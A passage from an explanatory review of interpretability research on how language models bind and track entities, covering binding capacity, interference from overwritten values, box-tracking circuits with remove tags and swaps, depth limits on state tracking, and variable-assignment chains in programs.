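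The controls show that the models knew the words and could handle two people with one object. But both controls also have simpler syntax, so they do not fully separate a storage problem from a grammatical one. "Alice prepares" can be a complete clause, meaning she gets ready. A model that read it this way would link "food" only to Bob, and could also score 75%. Sentences with verbs that always need an object, such as "Alice buys and Bob sells food", would reduce this ambiguity.

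It is not known how the successful models track both bindings. Bogdan and Lindsey tested only the models' answers, not their activations, but they suggest several possibilities. A model might form one vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes" and add both to "food", much as in the tensor product. It might put each name and its verb in a separate slot. Or it might store one binding at "food" and the other at the next token, such as the period, so that neither token has to carry both.

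The test also required the models to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first can restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food," which is the separated form that most of the models handled almost perfectly.

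## How many bindings a model can hold

Storing two bindings on one word is hard even for large models, but in an ordinary list each attribute belongs to one entity. The limit there is how many pairs the model can keep apart. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha measured it with texts in three parts:

1. A list of K pairs, each giving an entity and its task, which is a single token.
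2. D tokens of unrelated filler.
3. A question about the task of one entity, chosen at random.

The model is right if it scores the correct task above all the others in the pool, so guessing succeeds 4% of the time. Let p(K) be the share of correct answers with K pairs and b the 4% from guessing. The share of single-pair performance that remains is

r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (p(1) − b)

Binding capacity is the number of pairs at which r falls to one half. Ravulapalli and Chadha estimated it in two ways. K₅₀ is the point where a smooth curve fitted to the results crosses one half, and k* is the smallest number of pairs they tested at which r was below one half. If a model gets 96% right with one pair, r is one half when it gets 50% right. A K₅₀ of 20 then means the model gets about half of its answers right with 20 pairs, which is far from reliable recall.

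The lowest values of k* may involve hardly any binding, since a model could score 50% with two pairs and 33% with three by guessing at random among the answers in the prompt.

A threshold such as k* can also make a gradual decline look like a collapse. Suppose that recall is 60% with 8 pairs, 52% with 10, 48% with 12 and 41% with 16. Recorded only as above or below 50%, the same results show complete success up to 10 pairs and complete failure from 12. To avoid this, Ravulapalli and Chadha measured whole curves for 12 models and fitted

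r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K / K₅₀)^β)

where β sets the steepness. It ranged from about 0.5 to 1.8. Even at 1.8, the number of pairs has to grow about 11-fold for r to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A curve of this form is always smooth, however, so the fit cannot rule out a sharper drop.

The formula also implies that a higher K₅₀ does not guarantee better recall at every length. For example, a model with K₅₀ = 10 and β = 1.8 keeps 90% of its single-pair performance up to about 3 pairs, while a model with K₅₀ = 30 and β = 0.8 keeps it only up to about 2. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not observe such a reversal, but in their models a higher K₅₀ tended to go with a flatter curve.

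### Model size and training recipe

Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with the number of parameters N:

K₅₀ = c N^0.82

The fit uses 11 models from four families and has an R² of 0.73. Doubling the parameters multiplies the predicted capacity by 2^0.82 ≈ 1.77, so a K₅₀ of 20 would rise to about 35. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.67 to 1.25, which corresponds to a factor between 1.6 and 2.4 per doubling. Longer lists contain both more items and more tokens, and the experiment did not separate their effects, although the padded lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* suggest that the number of items matters more.

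Ravulapalli and Chadha got different results in a broader but coarser sweep. They obtained k* for 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters, and excluded one that could barely recall a single pair. In the other 29, k* ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test allowed. The median was 3 for the 17 models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for the 12 with newer recipes. "Recipe" here means everything that changed between the two groups, including data, tokenizer, optimizer and architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

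In the older Pythia series, k* was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula predicts a 16-fold increase in k* over that 29-fold range in size. In the newer Qwen2.5 series, k* rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 10 at 1.5 billion and 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The k* values of older and newer models also overlap, with the older OPT-6.7B reaching 24 and the newer OLMoE reaching 6. In OLMo-2, k* stayed at 16 through every stage of instruction tuning and related training.

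In the smooth curves, by contrast, recipe made no detectable difference once Ravulapalli and Chadha controlled for size. This is weaker evidence against an effect of recipe than it sounds, for several reasons:

- The curves stop at 3 billion parameters, and much of the contrast between Pythia and newer models comes from larger ones.
- Only three of the 11 models in the fit are newer ones.
- The fit leaves out a fourth newer model, OLMo-2-1B, because its recall was still above the halfway mark at 64 pairs, the longest list. Excluding the newer model with the highest capacity makes an advantage for newer recipes harder to detect.

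The two measurements also disagree about individual models. The sweep gives three GPT-2 models a k* of 3, but in the later experiment the GPT-2 family could not recall even one pair well enough to be included. Dropping those three models from the sweep hardly changes the gap between recipes. Being larger seems to help small models, but it cannot make up for whatever the Pythia models lack.

### Training small models on the task

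The models in both measurements had no special training on this task, but Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained small transformers on it from scratch. One with 5 million parameters learned to handle about 3.7 pairs. The formula predicts 0.14 of a pair for a model that size, but the definition of K₅₀ does not allow a capacity below one, so the 26-fold difference means little. The 3.7 is also a different quantity from K₅₀, based on how many training runs succeeded. Still, a tiny network can learn to bind several pairs, so a minimum size for binding does not explain the poor results of much larger pretrained models.

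Learning took much longer with more pairs. In two separate implementations, the median number of training steps t before the ability first formed was

t ≈ 766 K^2.58 and t ≈ 667 K^2.12

Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplied the training time by about six in one implementation and four in the other. The exponent for the second implementation is sensitive to the results for eight pairs, which come from only two runs. Without them, it falls to 1.7.

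Both formulas are based only on runs that succeeded before training stopped. If 40% of runs at some K succeed in that time, their median success time is the time by which 20% of all runs have succeeded. The median for all runs falls after the end of training, if it exists at all. If failures become more common as K grows, the reported times describe a smaller and faster fraction of the runs. The true exponent could be higher or lower, depending on how the failures are distributed.

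### Filler and the choice of baseline

Filler text between the list and the question reduces recall even when the list has only one pair. Adding 256 tokens of filler lowered single-pair recall by a median of 14 percentage points across the 12 models. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost less than 2 points and Pythia-410M lost 54.

This loss makes it unclear what should count as "half" when measuring capacity with filler. In the following made-up example, filler removes a quarter of the model's performance above chance, whatever the number of pairs:

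| Pairs | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 73% |
| 8 | 65% | 50% |
| 12 | 50% | 38.5% |

Without filler, the halfway mark is 50% and the capacity is 12 pairs. With filler, the same model's capacity depends on which halfway mark we use. It is 8 pairs, a loss of one third, if we keep the 50% mark, but still 12 if we use 38.5%, the halfway mark based on the single-pair score of 73% with filler.

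The real models showed the same split. The median model kept 54% of its capacity when measured against single-pair recall without filler, and 96% when measured against single-pair recall with filler. Much of the apparent loss of capacity therefore occurs even with a single pair. In practice, the recall itself is more useful than either figure. If a job requires 75% accuracy, the model in the example cannot do it with filler, even for one pair.

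The models with the highest capacity did not decline more slowly when filler was added, either. With eight pairs and no filler, eight models scored between 27% and 96%. After 256 tokens of filler, all of them scored between 10% and 31%.

### Overwritten values

Earlier values of the same variable, unlike irrelevant filler, are plausible wrong answers. A patient's record might give a blood pressure of 120, then 128, then 125, and only the last is current. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a shuffled stream of values for 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "tools". Each key received between 3 and 400 values, and the model then had to give the latest value of every key.

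Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. As updates accumulated, models returned much older values, and eventually words that had never appeared in the text. Telling them to ignore the earlier values helped very little. When each key received all its updates in a row, however, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

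Adding updates also makes the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed only how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it reported two keys, but less than 5% of the time when it reported all 46. Input length cannot explain this drop, since the text was the same in both cases. But the text also contained the same old values, so the drop may have more to do with tracking and writing out many answers than with interference from those values.

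Among open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but context length, the amount of text a model can accept, made no significant difference. Size class and context length together explained only 26% of the variation between models.

Old values also disrupt new ones more than new values disrupt old ones. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found this asymmetry in all 39 models it tested, whereas people usually show the opposite when they learn pairs of words. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

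### Lost storage or failed access

A wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the binding properly, or that it stored the binding but failed to retrieve it. Recall scores can't distinguish these. Let s be the probability that the model has stored the binding, and a the probability that it then retrieves it. If the model guesses whenever either step fails, its recall is

p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

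With b = 4%, a score of 52% requires s · a = 0.5. The model might have stored half the bindings and retrieved all of those, or stored all the bindings and retrieved half. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the same ambiguity applies to the entire recall curve.

Storage limits how many bindings some architectures can hold. Linear attention compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a state of S numbers could support about S/32 pairs, or about 32 pairs when S = 1,024. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made much less difference. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reported that Mamba-2, whose state also has a fixed size, recalled less as the number of facts grew. An ordinary transformer keeps separate keys and values for every token, so it has no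 fixed store to fill. It can still fail to store a binding, for instance by giving two pairs tags that are too similar.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found that models whose entity vectors overlapped more tended to have a lower k* (r = −0.52), which is consistent with this kind of crowding. If overlap caused the errors, it should also predict which questions a given model gets wrong, but it added almost nothing to predictions in the seven models they tested. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher predicted risk of error than a randomly chosen correct one, where chance is 0.5. The pair's place in the list alone gave 0.59 to 0.84, and adding overlap never raised this by as much as 0.005. Overlap also failed to predict which wrong task the model would name.

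The effect of position only partly fits an order code that blurs in the middle of the list, since late items had no advantage here. Early pairs might be easier to store or easier to find, and the effect doesn't distinguish between the two. Overlap isn't fully ruled out either, because the vectors came from the entity tokens, which precede the tasks and so can't contain the complete binding.

The clearest evidence of failed access comes from the N-back test, in which the model sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models get worse as N grows, even though a transformer with only two layers can learn to solve such tasks perfectly. They attribute the errors to interference between remembered items, which the models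 mix in overlapping representations.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested this against the alternative that attention is too imprecise to find the right letter, using 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models' false matches were lures, letters that had appeared at nearly the right distance. With N = 2, models wrongly accepted a median of 79% of the lures one place off, but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

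When models missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most had attended to the right letter in all but 7–16% of these cases. With lures, the heads mostly attended to the wrong place, as we would expect if they match by letter rather than position. But the models still contained the information needed to reject the lures. With N = 2, a linear probe correctly identified 95% of the lures that a typical model had accepted.

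Gong then compared how two repairs affected d′, a measure of how well the model separates matches from non-matches, where 0 is chance. The median model scored 2.57 with N = 1 and 0.91 with N = 4.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the main heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information at all earlier positions except the right one | +0.60 |
| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |

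Weakening the competing letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, which could not have happened if the models had lost the right letter. The method requires knowing the right letter in advance, so it is useful as a test but not as a practical fix. N-back also requires finding an item by its distance, whereas a question about Ann supplies her name. Testing whether the same interference limits recall of entities and attributes would require the same intervention on a list of pairs.

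*When Context Changes* (2026) likewise describes failures on overwritten values as competition between associations the model has retained. Both the old and new values remain in the text, so a model that returns an old value has not run out of capacity for the new one.

### Recall in frontier models

The capacity estimates come from open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the best current systems recall far more. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes MRCR v2, a common test for these systems. Several requests in the same format, each with its reply, are scattered through a long text, and the model has to give the reply to one of them, such as the fifth. To do this, it has to link each reply to its place in the order.

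In the version with eight such requests, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100.0% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Progress has been fast and uneven. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, from earlier in 2026, reports that this smaller model scored 77.3% at 128,000 tokens and 26.6% at a million.

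These scores can't be converted into a K₅₀. The test has only eight similar items, so it measures how well models keep a few bindings apart over a long distance, and a perfect score doesn't show the most pairs a model can hold. OpenAI also reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, while the small models in the capacity experiments had to answer immediately.

Reasoning can help a lot when the text gives the model something to look up again. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested models that can answer with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the number of swaps the models could follow among four objects by a median factor of 4.6, but it brought no median gain in counting identical items. Across 205 models, including recent frontier ones, exact counting failed at a median of 50 items, and the best model reached 627.

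Dai and Fan suggest that a model can write down the location of a named object and find that note again, but cannot tie a running count to one of many identical items. In lists of entities and attributes, every entity also has a name, so reasoning should help with long lists too, though neither of these tasks measures that directly.

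## What happens when the text changes an entity's state

In a plain list, each statement about an entity stays true to the end. When later events change the facts, a model has to combine several sentences to answer correctly. If a peach starts in Box 1 and someone later removes it, a model that uses only the opening description will get the box's contents wrong. The causal mask prevents the later sentence from changing the vector at the first "peach", so the model has to record the change at a later position in the text.

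A language model could work out what a box contains in two ways. It might update its representation as it reads, so that after each sentence some vector encodes the current contents of every box. The answer to any question would then be ready. Or it might wait until a question names a box, and then have to find all the relevant events and reconcile them at once.

### Probing for a picture of the world

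Tang and colleagues compared these two hypotheses in CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model with extra training on code. They used the boxes task with its put, remove and move operations. At the last token before the answer, they trained three sets of linear probes:

- **Global probes** predict which of the seven boxes contains a given object, or that none does.
- **Local probes** predict whether the object is in the box that the question names.
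- **Mention probes** predict whether the text mentions the object at all.

For objects that appeared in the text, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12). The local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so the last token carries information about objects in other boxes, but apparently not about which box each one is in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

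The model might instead store each box's current state at the sentence that last changed it. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number in each event. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of their predictions were correct. The local probes at the end of the question did much better, finding 63% of the objects with 57% of their predictions correct, though these results are less impressive than an accuracy of 0.9 suggests.

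Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model replays the events in order through its layers after reading the question. If it did, probes should read the box's earlier states best in earlier layers. Instead, they read those states best in about the same layers as the final state, and less accurately, as we would expect if the probes were picking up objects that the two states had in common.

These results favor the view that the models assemble a box's contents when they reach the question, but the models might still track the boxes as they read, in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The models were also unreliable in the format used for the probes, which included no worked examples. CodeLlama-13B listed a box's contents exactly right at most 23% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B at most 56%. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B scored 91% when one event affected the box and 57%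 when seven did. A model that tracks boxes more reliably might represent them differently.

### Putting an object into a box

"Put the watch into Box 1" creates a new binding, much as "the watch is in Box 1" does in an opening description. Tang and colleagues used path patching to trace one circuit for objects in the description and another for objects added by a later event. Both circuits had the same four functional groups of heads as the static boxes circuit. They shared many heads in the groups that carry the position code to the last token and fetch the object, but few in the groups that gather information at the box numbers.

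Different heads can still perform the same function. Tang and colleagues replaced one group of heads at a time with its counterpart from the other circuit. Accuracy was best preserved when they replaced the group that first links an object to its box, even though the two versions of that group had few heads in common.

The circuits also pass on position in the same form. In one example, the original text and the text that supplied the activations were as follows:

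| | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The apple is in Box 1, the jade is in Box 2 | The cake is in Box 3, the orange is in Box 1 |
| Events | Put the map in Box 3. Put the photo in Box 1. | Put the pear in Box 1. Put the pin in Box 3. |
| Contents of Box 1 | apple, photo | orange, pear |

In the other text, Box 1 holds the second object in the description and the first object added later. Copying the last token's middle-layer activations from that text made the model favor "jade" and "map", the objects in those positions in the original text. Tang and colleagues then looked for a small subspace that would transfer only the position of the described object. The subspace they found also transferred the position of the added object just as well, and a subspace trained on added objects also transferred the positions of described ones.

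CodeLlama-13B's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its full answer was right only 19% of the time. It usually named either the objects from the description or the added ones, but seldom both.

### Removing an object from every box

Removal is harder to trace because the correct result is that a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence removing it. A removal sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's score less, so it fell behind the others. It fell furthest behind when the sentence named the box in the question, but it also fell behind when the object was removed from a different box, which should have made no difference. Most of the other models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, showed the same effect.

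Tang and colleagues suspected that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object. They trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed. Within a removal sentence, the probes worked at both the object and the box number, but better at the box number. They then erased the probes' directions from one token at a time to see which signal mattered.

Erasing the remove tags at the object, in early layers, made the model name the removed object again while still naming the others in the box. Erasing them at the box number had no effect, so the model does not use the information that a probe reads most easily. The tag that matters is on the object and is not tied to a box, so the removal applies to every box. For added objects, however, erasing the "present" signal at the box number made the model leave the object out. A move combines the two mechanisms by giving the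 object a remove tag and its new box a signal that the object is present.

It is not known how the remove tag later lowers the object's score. Tang and colleagues tested whether the removal circuit passes on a position, as the other circuits do, but the best intervention had the predicted effect only about 15% of the time.

### Three failures that a global tag predicts

A global tag gives the right answer in the original boxes task, because no two boxes ever hold the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which it should fail:

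- **Removal from the wrong box:** The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two objects with the same name:** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0." Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- **Return of a removed object:** The text takes a peach out of Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0, which should now contain it.

They tested 300 texts of each kind. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag in a single layer made the model include it in those cases.

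| Text | Model | Object wrongly left out | Restored by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% |
| Return of a removed object | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% |

An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the speaker named the wrong box and wants the hat gone. The pill example is the clearest test because no similar interpretation would justify forgetting the second pill.

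The repair would cut CodeLlama-13B's errors about pills from 56% to about 15% of texts, if it didn't make any correct answers wrong. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best. The 50% in the last row is unreliable because it is based on about three failures.

Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama-13B much less with returned objects. In those cases the model also has to track that the peach went into Box 0 after it was removed, and erasing a tag adds no information about the order of events. The larger model almost never made this mistake, so it must have some way of giving priority to the later event.

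### Swapping the contents of two boxes

The instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" doesn't name the items, so to answer a question about Box R, the model has to look up what was in Box S before the swap. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies such swaps in four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families.

Their hypothesis is that the model keeps the original binding IDs and redirects the search when a question arrives. If a swap affects the boxes with IDs i and j, a question about the box with ID k leads to the object with ID ρ(k):

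ρ(k) = j if k = i

ρ(k) = i if k = j

ρ(k) = k otherwise

Suppose Box R contains a rabbit (ID 0), Box S a sock (ID 1) and Box T a toy (ID 2), and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. To answer a question about Box R, the model starts from ID 0. Since ρ(0) = 1, it retrieves the object with ID 1, the sock. Box T keeps its ID because ρ(2) = 2, so the model still retrieves the toy. The model never needs to store "Box R contains the sock".

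Interchange interventions in Gemma-2-9B supported this account. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. The sock's direct route is not conclusive evidence, because a model could update all its pointers at the swap and still fetch the word from where it first appeared.

A more informative test replaced the vector at the period after the swap sentence with one from a text with a different arrangement. If that vector held the whole new arrangement, the replacement should have changed the answers about all three boxes, but it had a clear effect on only one. Replacing the vector at the final colon, where the answer begins, had a stronger effect for every box. That result is less informative because the colon comes after the question, so its vector should reflect the question under either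 hypothesis. The model could also store the new arrangement across several tokens in the swap sentence, which replacing the period's vector alone would miss.

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the heads involved, and described them in five groups, from the earliest step to the last:

| Group | Name | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| E | Binding anchor | Writes which box is which at the box's token |
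| D | Swap position transmitter | Carries this information along the swap sentence |
| C | Position updater | Uses it to attend to the box that now matters |
| B | Dereferencer | Reads the resulting binding and passes it on as a pointer |
| A | Answer retriever | Follows the pointer to the object and raises its score |

After Oh and Demberg removed heads that contributed little, 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads remained, none of them from Group E. They suggest that the information this group would supply may already be in the residual stream. With only these 38 heads, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads, about what guessing among three objects would give.

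| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

The dereferencer heads seem to determine where the model attends. Oh and Demberg replaced these heads' attention pattern in the text about the rabbit and the sock with the pattern from a text that listed Box S first. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object, by 6.79 in Gemma-2-9B.

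They next tested whether the heads find the object by matching binding IDs. They estimated the average difference between two IDs in the heads' queries and keys, then added it to the queries, the keys, or both. Changing only the query or only the keys should make the query match the other object's key, and changing both should restore the original match. The table shows how far attention shifted toward the other binding, measured as the change in the log ratio of attention between the two bindings.

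| Model | Random direction | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

The results for Gemma-2-9B matched the prediction. In the Llama models, only changing the key had much effect, and changing the query as well did not cancel it. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma models express the binding in both queries and keys, while Llama models express it mainly in the keys. The evidence for a difference between families comes largely from one Gemma model, since the shifts in Gemma-3-12B were small. The Llama queries must also contain something that selects a key. Perhaps they encode it in a way that adding an average difference cannot change, a limitation that Oh and Demberg acknowledge.

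The main experiments used three boxes and one swap. The flow of information looked similar when Oh and Demberg added boxes and an irrelevant swap, but they did not trace what happens when several swaps affect the same box. In that case, the model would have to apply several remappings in the right order instead of redirecting the search only once.

### Models that combine updates across layers

Transformers can learn to combine long chains of updates. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of up to 100 permutations, or rearrangements, of three or five objects. The model had to give the arrangement after every step. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M on a million such sequences.

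One of the methods the models learned depends on a property called associativity: permutations can be grouped in any way, as long as they stay in order. For four permutations,

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

The model can therefore combine neighboring pairs in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on. In the idealized algorithm, the last token of a sequence of eight holds the following:

| After layer | Combined permutations at the last token |
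|---|---|
| 1 | a₇a₈ |
| 2 | a₅a₆a₇a₈ |
| 3 | a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅a₆a₇a₈ |

Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers could cover 128 steps. Until the last layer in the table, the token holds the combined effect of the most recent steps, not the positions of the objects.

To test for this, Li and colleagues altered the first permutation in a sequence and then restored the original activations for the tokens up to some point, one layer at a time. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially more tokens to bring back the original answer. The share of states that a probe could read also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Both results fit the doubling algorithm but not a model that applies one permutation per layer.

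Other models took a partial shortcut by first computing whether the combined permutation amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements. They then used a similar doubling process to choose among the remaining arrangements. These models usually did worse on long sequences. In some cases, the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned.

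Tang and colleagues found nothing like this in the boxes task. They suggest that their models had less reason to combine updates because the text names every object that an event affects. Li and colleagues also trained their models differently, rewarding them for giving the state after each step, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict the next word.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast. In the standard boxes texts, the last event that names an object determines where the object is, although Tang and colleagues call entity tracking fundamentally sequential. If the text moves an apple to Box 4, then Box 2 and then Box 5, a model can ignore the first two moves. Waiting until the question to work out the answer is sensible for such a task, although a global remove tag is a poor way to do it. In a chain of swaps or permutations, however, every relevant step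 can affect the result.

### Why one pass limits long chains

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain the difficulty by writing each new state as a function of the old state and the latest input:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

If a model computes the old state in layer 10, it can compute the new one only in a later layer, because information in a transformer never flows from a later layer to an earlier one. Each further update needs a still later layer, until none are left. Attention can read every earlier token at once, but *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out that attention cannot combine a whole sequence of updates while fully respecting their order.

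Grouping the updates delays the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to track a system with finitely many states through n inputs. By their construction, 32 layers can handle sequences of up to 107 inputs, and 80 layers can handle about 440,000. These figures correspond to

layers = 4 log₂ n + 5

so doubling the length costs only four more layers. A model with a fixed number of layers still can't solve the hardest of these problems at every length, assuming a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist. As Mozer and colleagues note, it doesn't show that training will find them.

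The depth needed to track a chain of updates depends on the kind of update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds and tests them with the StateBench benchmark. The examples below restate them using boxes of coins.

| Update | Example | Small transformers trained on the task | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | Box 1 holds 4 coins throughout. | Learned it, but failed on much longer texts | Did well |
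| Overwrite | Box 1 now holds 2 coins. | Learned it, but failed on much longer texts | Did well |
| Change relative to the old value | Add 5 coins to Box 1. | Learned it, but failed on much longer texts | Fell to chance on long texts |
| Swap | Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. | Did not fully learn it | Fell to chance on long texts |

The small transformers had 275 million parameters and trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. The frontier models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Their accuracy on the two harder kinds of update fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The frontier models handle overwriting well, and the boxes task resembles overwriting because each event specifies where an object ends up.

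Some other architectures avoid the limit by carrying a state forward from token to token. In the same experiments, models using one of these, Gated DeltaNet, fully learned the swaps at the training lengths. The better of two versions kept working on sequences roughly ten times as long.

### What written reasoning changes

A model that writes out its reasoning can write down the current state and read it back as input, so the next update can start again from the first layer. In the rabbit and sock example, once the model has written "Box R now contains the sock", that sentence is an ordinary binding, and the model can answer a later question about Box R without remapping. Tang and colleagues add that short written steps would give the model less text over which to preserve its tags.

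He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the difference with small transformers trained on permutations of five objects. There were 60 possible answers, so guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. Without written steps, the number of permutations that a model could follow depended on its depth:

| Layers | Permutations followed in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
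| 8 | about 110 |

Models that learned to write the running result after every permutation were always right on sequences of up to 128 permutations, the longest tested. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, so the benefit came from the steps' content, not the extra tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, for the hardest tracking problems, the number of steps a model writes out must grow faster than log n, so adding layers is in theory more efficient. In He and colleagues' experiments, models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, stayed at chance. A four-layer model could follow about 30 permutations in one pass and should have managed two at a time, so limited depth alone can't explain the failure. Training apparently failed to find a solution that the architecture allows.

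Written reasoning helped existing models less. He and colleagues described the same problem to Qwen3 models as a series of rotations of an object. Without the content of their reasoning, all the models scored at most 3%. With it, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight, and no model scored above 7.5% on longer sequences. If each step had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall from 62% after four rotations to about 38% after eight and 24% after twelve. Accuracy fell faster than that, so individual steps seem to become less reliable as the sequence grows.

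## Following chains of variable assignments in programs

A question can take several steps to answer even when nothing in the text changes. If a program contains the lines a = 3, b = a and c = b, then c is 3, although no line assigns 3 to c. Finding the value requires dereferencing, which means following each variable to what it was assigned until the chain ends in a number. The sums that Davies and colleagues used to find variable-binding heads required only one lookup, because the text gave each variable's number directly.

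In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer to follow chains of variable assignments and examined how it did so at different points in training.

### The 17-line programs

Each program has 16 assignments and a last line that asks for the value of one variable. An assignment gives a variable, written as a single letter, either a digit or the value of an earlier variable. Here is a shorter program of the same kind:

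| Line | Program | In the chain for c? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 7 | No |
| 2 | f = d | No |
| 3 | a = 3 | Yes |
| 4 | b = a | Yes |
| 5 | e = b | No |
| 6 | c = b | Yes |
| 7 | #c: | The question |

The answer is 3, which is three hops from c. Line 6 assigns b to c, line 4 assigns a to b, and line 3 assigns 3 to a. The other lines are distractors. Lines 1 and 2 form a separate chain that ends in 7, and line 5 branches off the chain for c. A model that picked the first number in the program would answer 7. One that picked the most recent number would answer 3 here, but would be wrong if asked about f.

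Because of the causal mask, the vector at the "a" on line 3 can't contain the number that follows it. For the model to find the value of a on line 4, the vector at the token "3" has to contain information that identifies 3 as a's value.

Wu and colleagues found in early experiments that simpler programs let models succeed without following the chain, for instance by choosing the number at the start of the longest chain. They therefore generated programs with several long chains. Each line had a 30% chance of assigning a digit and otherwise extended an existing chain. The probability of extending a chain was proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. They also balanced the questions between one, two, three and four hops. This gave 450,000 programs for training and 49,000 for testing.

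### Three phases of learning

The model has 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers with eight attention heads each. It started from random weights and saw no ordinary text or code, only these programs and their answers, which it went through 15 times. Its accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | Guesses a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | Favors the numbers on the first two lines |
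| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

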